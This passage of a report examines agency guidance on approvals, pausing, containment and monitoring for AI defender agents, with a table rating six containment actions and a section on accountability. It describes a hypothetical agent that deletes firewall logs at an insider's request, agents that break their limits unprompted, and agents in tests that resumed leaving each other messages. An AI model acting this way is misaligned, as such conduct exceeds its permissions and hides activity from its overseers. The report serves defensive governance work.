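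The agencies want organisations to classify each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. High-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, should always wait for a person, and any request to delete logs should be held until someone has reviewed it. The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it.

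For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree, and a person as well when the stakes are high. As with detectors, this helps less if the agents miss the same things.

Yet the same guidance recommends some automatic responses, including rules that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly and monitoring that can pause it. Restricting permissions and pausing are the mildest things a defender agent might do to the retailer's order agent. The agencies also recommend containment measures that limit the damage from unexpected behaviour, and ways to return an agent to a known good state. They would extend an agent's independence gradually and withdraw it after failures.

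The agencies recommend that agents stop and alert a person when they are uncertain, but this needs adapting for defender agents. Stopping is usually safe for an order agent, while a defender agent that stops may let an attacker continue. It would do better to pause the suspicious session and then wait for the engineer.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) is closer to the second position. The document is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision, though the agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy them. It covers agents that break their limits without being told to, so it doesn't treat prompt injection as this kind of incident.

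The three agencies advise these organisations to decide in advance how to respond to each defined scenario, write that response down, and build systems that enforce it automatically. The organisations should also be able to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, even after a near miss.

The agencies' ten practices also include validating and securing the monitors, shutting down undesired activity, and verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. A defender agent is a monitor, so the retailer should protect it from the agents it watches. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on AI for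 this during tests, because there is too much data for people to read.

Johnson also reports that the agencies want executives to hear about the risks and then be personally involved in pausing or restarting a project. A project often has to be stopped before executives can decide, but restarting it can usually wait for them. A longer wait before restarting might have helped in OpenAI's July tests, since the agents were soon leaving each other messages again.

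### Sorting six actions

None of this guidance rates a defender agent's individual responses. The table applies the agencies' criteria to the retailer, using the pace of the earlier theft, 1,500 records a minute.

| Action | Can it be undone? | Who is affected by a mistake | Cost of a ten-minute delay | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one call | Yes, by allowing the next attempt | One task | The call runs, and one call may be enough to delete a table | None |
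| Pause an agent | Yes, after checking for repeated steps | Customers waiting for that agent | Up to 15,000 records | None, but page an engineer |
| Revoke a session | Mostly, though unsaved work may be lost | One user, or everyone who shares the role | Up to 15,000 records | None if only one user or agent is affected |
| Rotate a shared key | Only by letting the thief's copy work again | Up to 40 services | High if someone is using the stolen key, otherwise low | A person, except during a confirmed theft |
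| Patch production | Yes, but the flaw returns too | Every customer of the website | Low while a filter blocks the attack | A person, though the agent can add a tested filter alone |
| Isolate a critical machine | Yes, but lost orders don't come back | Every service that depends on the machine | Very high if an attacker is destroying data | A person, except in cases agreed beforehand |

Supporters of the second and third positions would mostly agree on the first three rows. A strict supporter of the first position would object even to those, but would have to accept that a harmful call may finish before anyone reads the approval request.

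The last three rows are harder to decide. Each action can interrupt the whole shop, so a mistake could easily do more harm than a wrongly locked account. Giving each service its own key would leave fewer difficult cases. The retailer could also agree in advance that the defender agent may isolate the customer database if a canary credential has raised an alarm and a large export is under way. In any other case, the agent would ask a person for approval before isolating it.

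A mild action can also give a person more time to approve a stronger one. If pausing the order agent cuts the rate of loss by 60%, the longest worthwhile wait at a 47% probability rises from 2.3 minutes to 5.6. The defender agent can page the engineer as soon as it has paused the order agent, then page a second person if the engineer doesn't answer within two minutes. The retailer should also decide beforehand what the defender agent should do if neither replies.

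The positions differ most on actions that aren't on any list. Under the second, the agent has to wait for a person even if it has correctly worked out an unusual response. The third lets it act immediately, but also lets it act when an attacker has misled it, and caps and automatic rollback would limit only some of the damage. For now, the retailer has better reason to add tested actions to its list after each incident or drill than to let the agent invent them on a live shop.

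### Who answers for a preapproved action?

One security chief (CISO) in the interviews asked who would be responsible for a model's mistake: "The analyst? The SOC [security operations centre] manager? The CISO? The vendor?" The security chief added that customers whose files had been encrypted because of such a mistake wouldn't care about the technology and would want accountability.

Neither the May guidance nor CISA's advice to name the people who may carry out preapproved containment fully settles who is responsible for errors. ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to assign that responsibility clearly and to write legal accountability into their policies, but let each organisation choose who is responsible. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among its areas for future work. The law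 is also unclear to people in the field. Of the European interviewees, one was convinced that there were no relevant regulations, while another thought regulations might rule out automation.

Within a company, responsibility for a mistake should fall on whoever could have prevented it. If the retailer's head of online sales agreed that the agent could pause the checkout under certain conditions, and those conditions were met, that manager should answer for the decision even if there was no attack. The security team should answer for whether the detector identified the conditions correctly. If the agent did something outside its list of approved actions, the people who set its permissions bear the most responsibility, and the supplier may share the blame if its software failed to enforce those permissions.

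The on-call engineer becomes responsible after being paged, but only for choices they had the time and information to make. An engineer who presses "approve" ten seconds after waking up shouldn't become responsible for a rule that someone else wrote. The log should therefore record which rule the agent applied, who approved that rule and what evidence the engineer saw.
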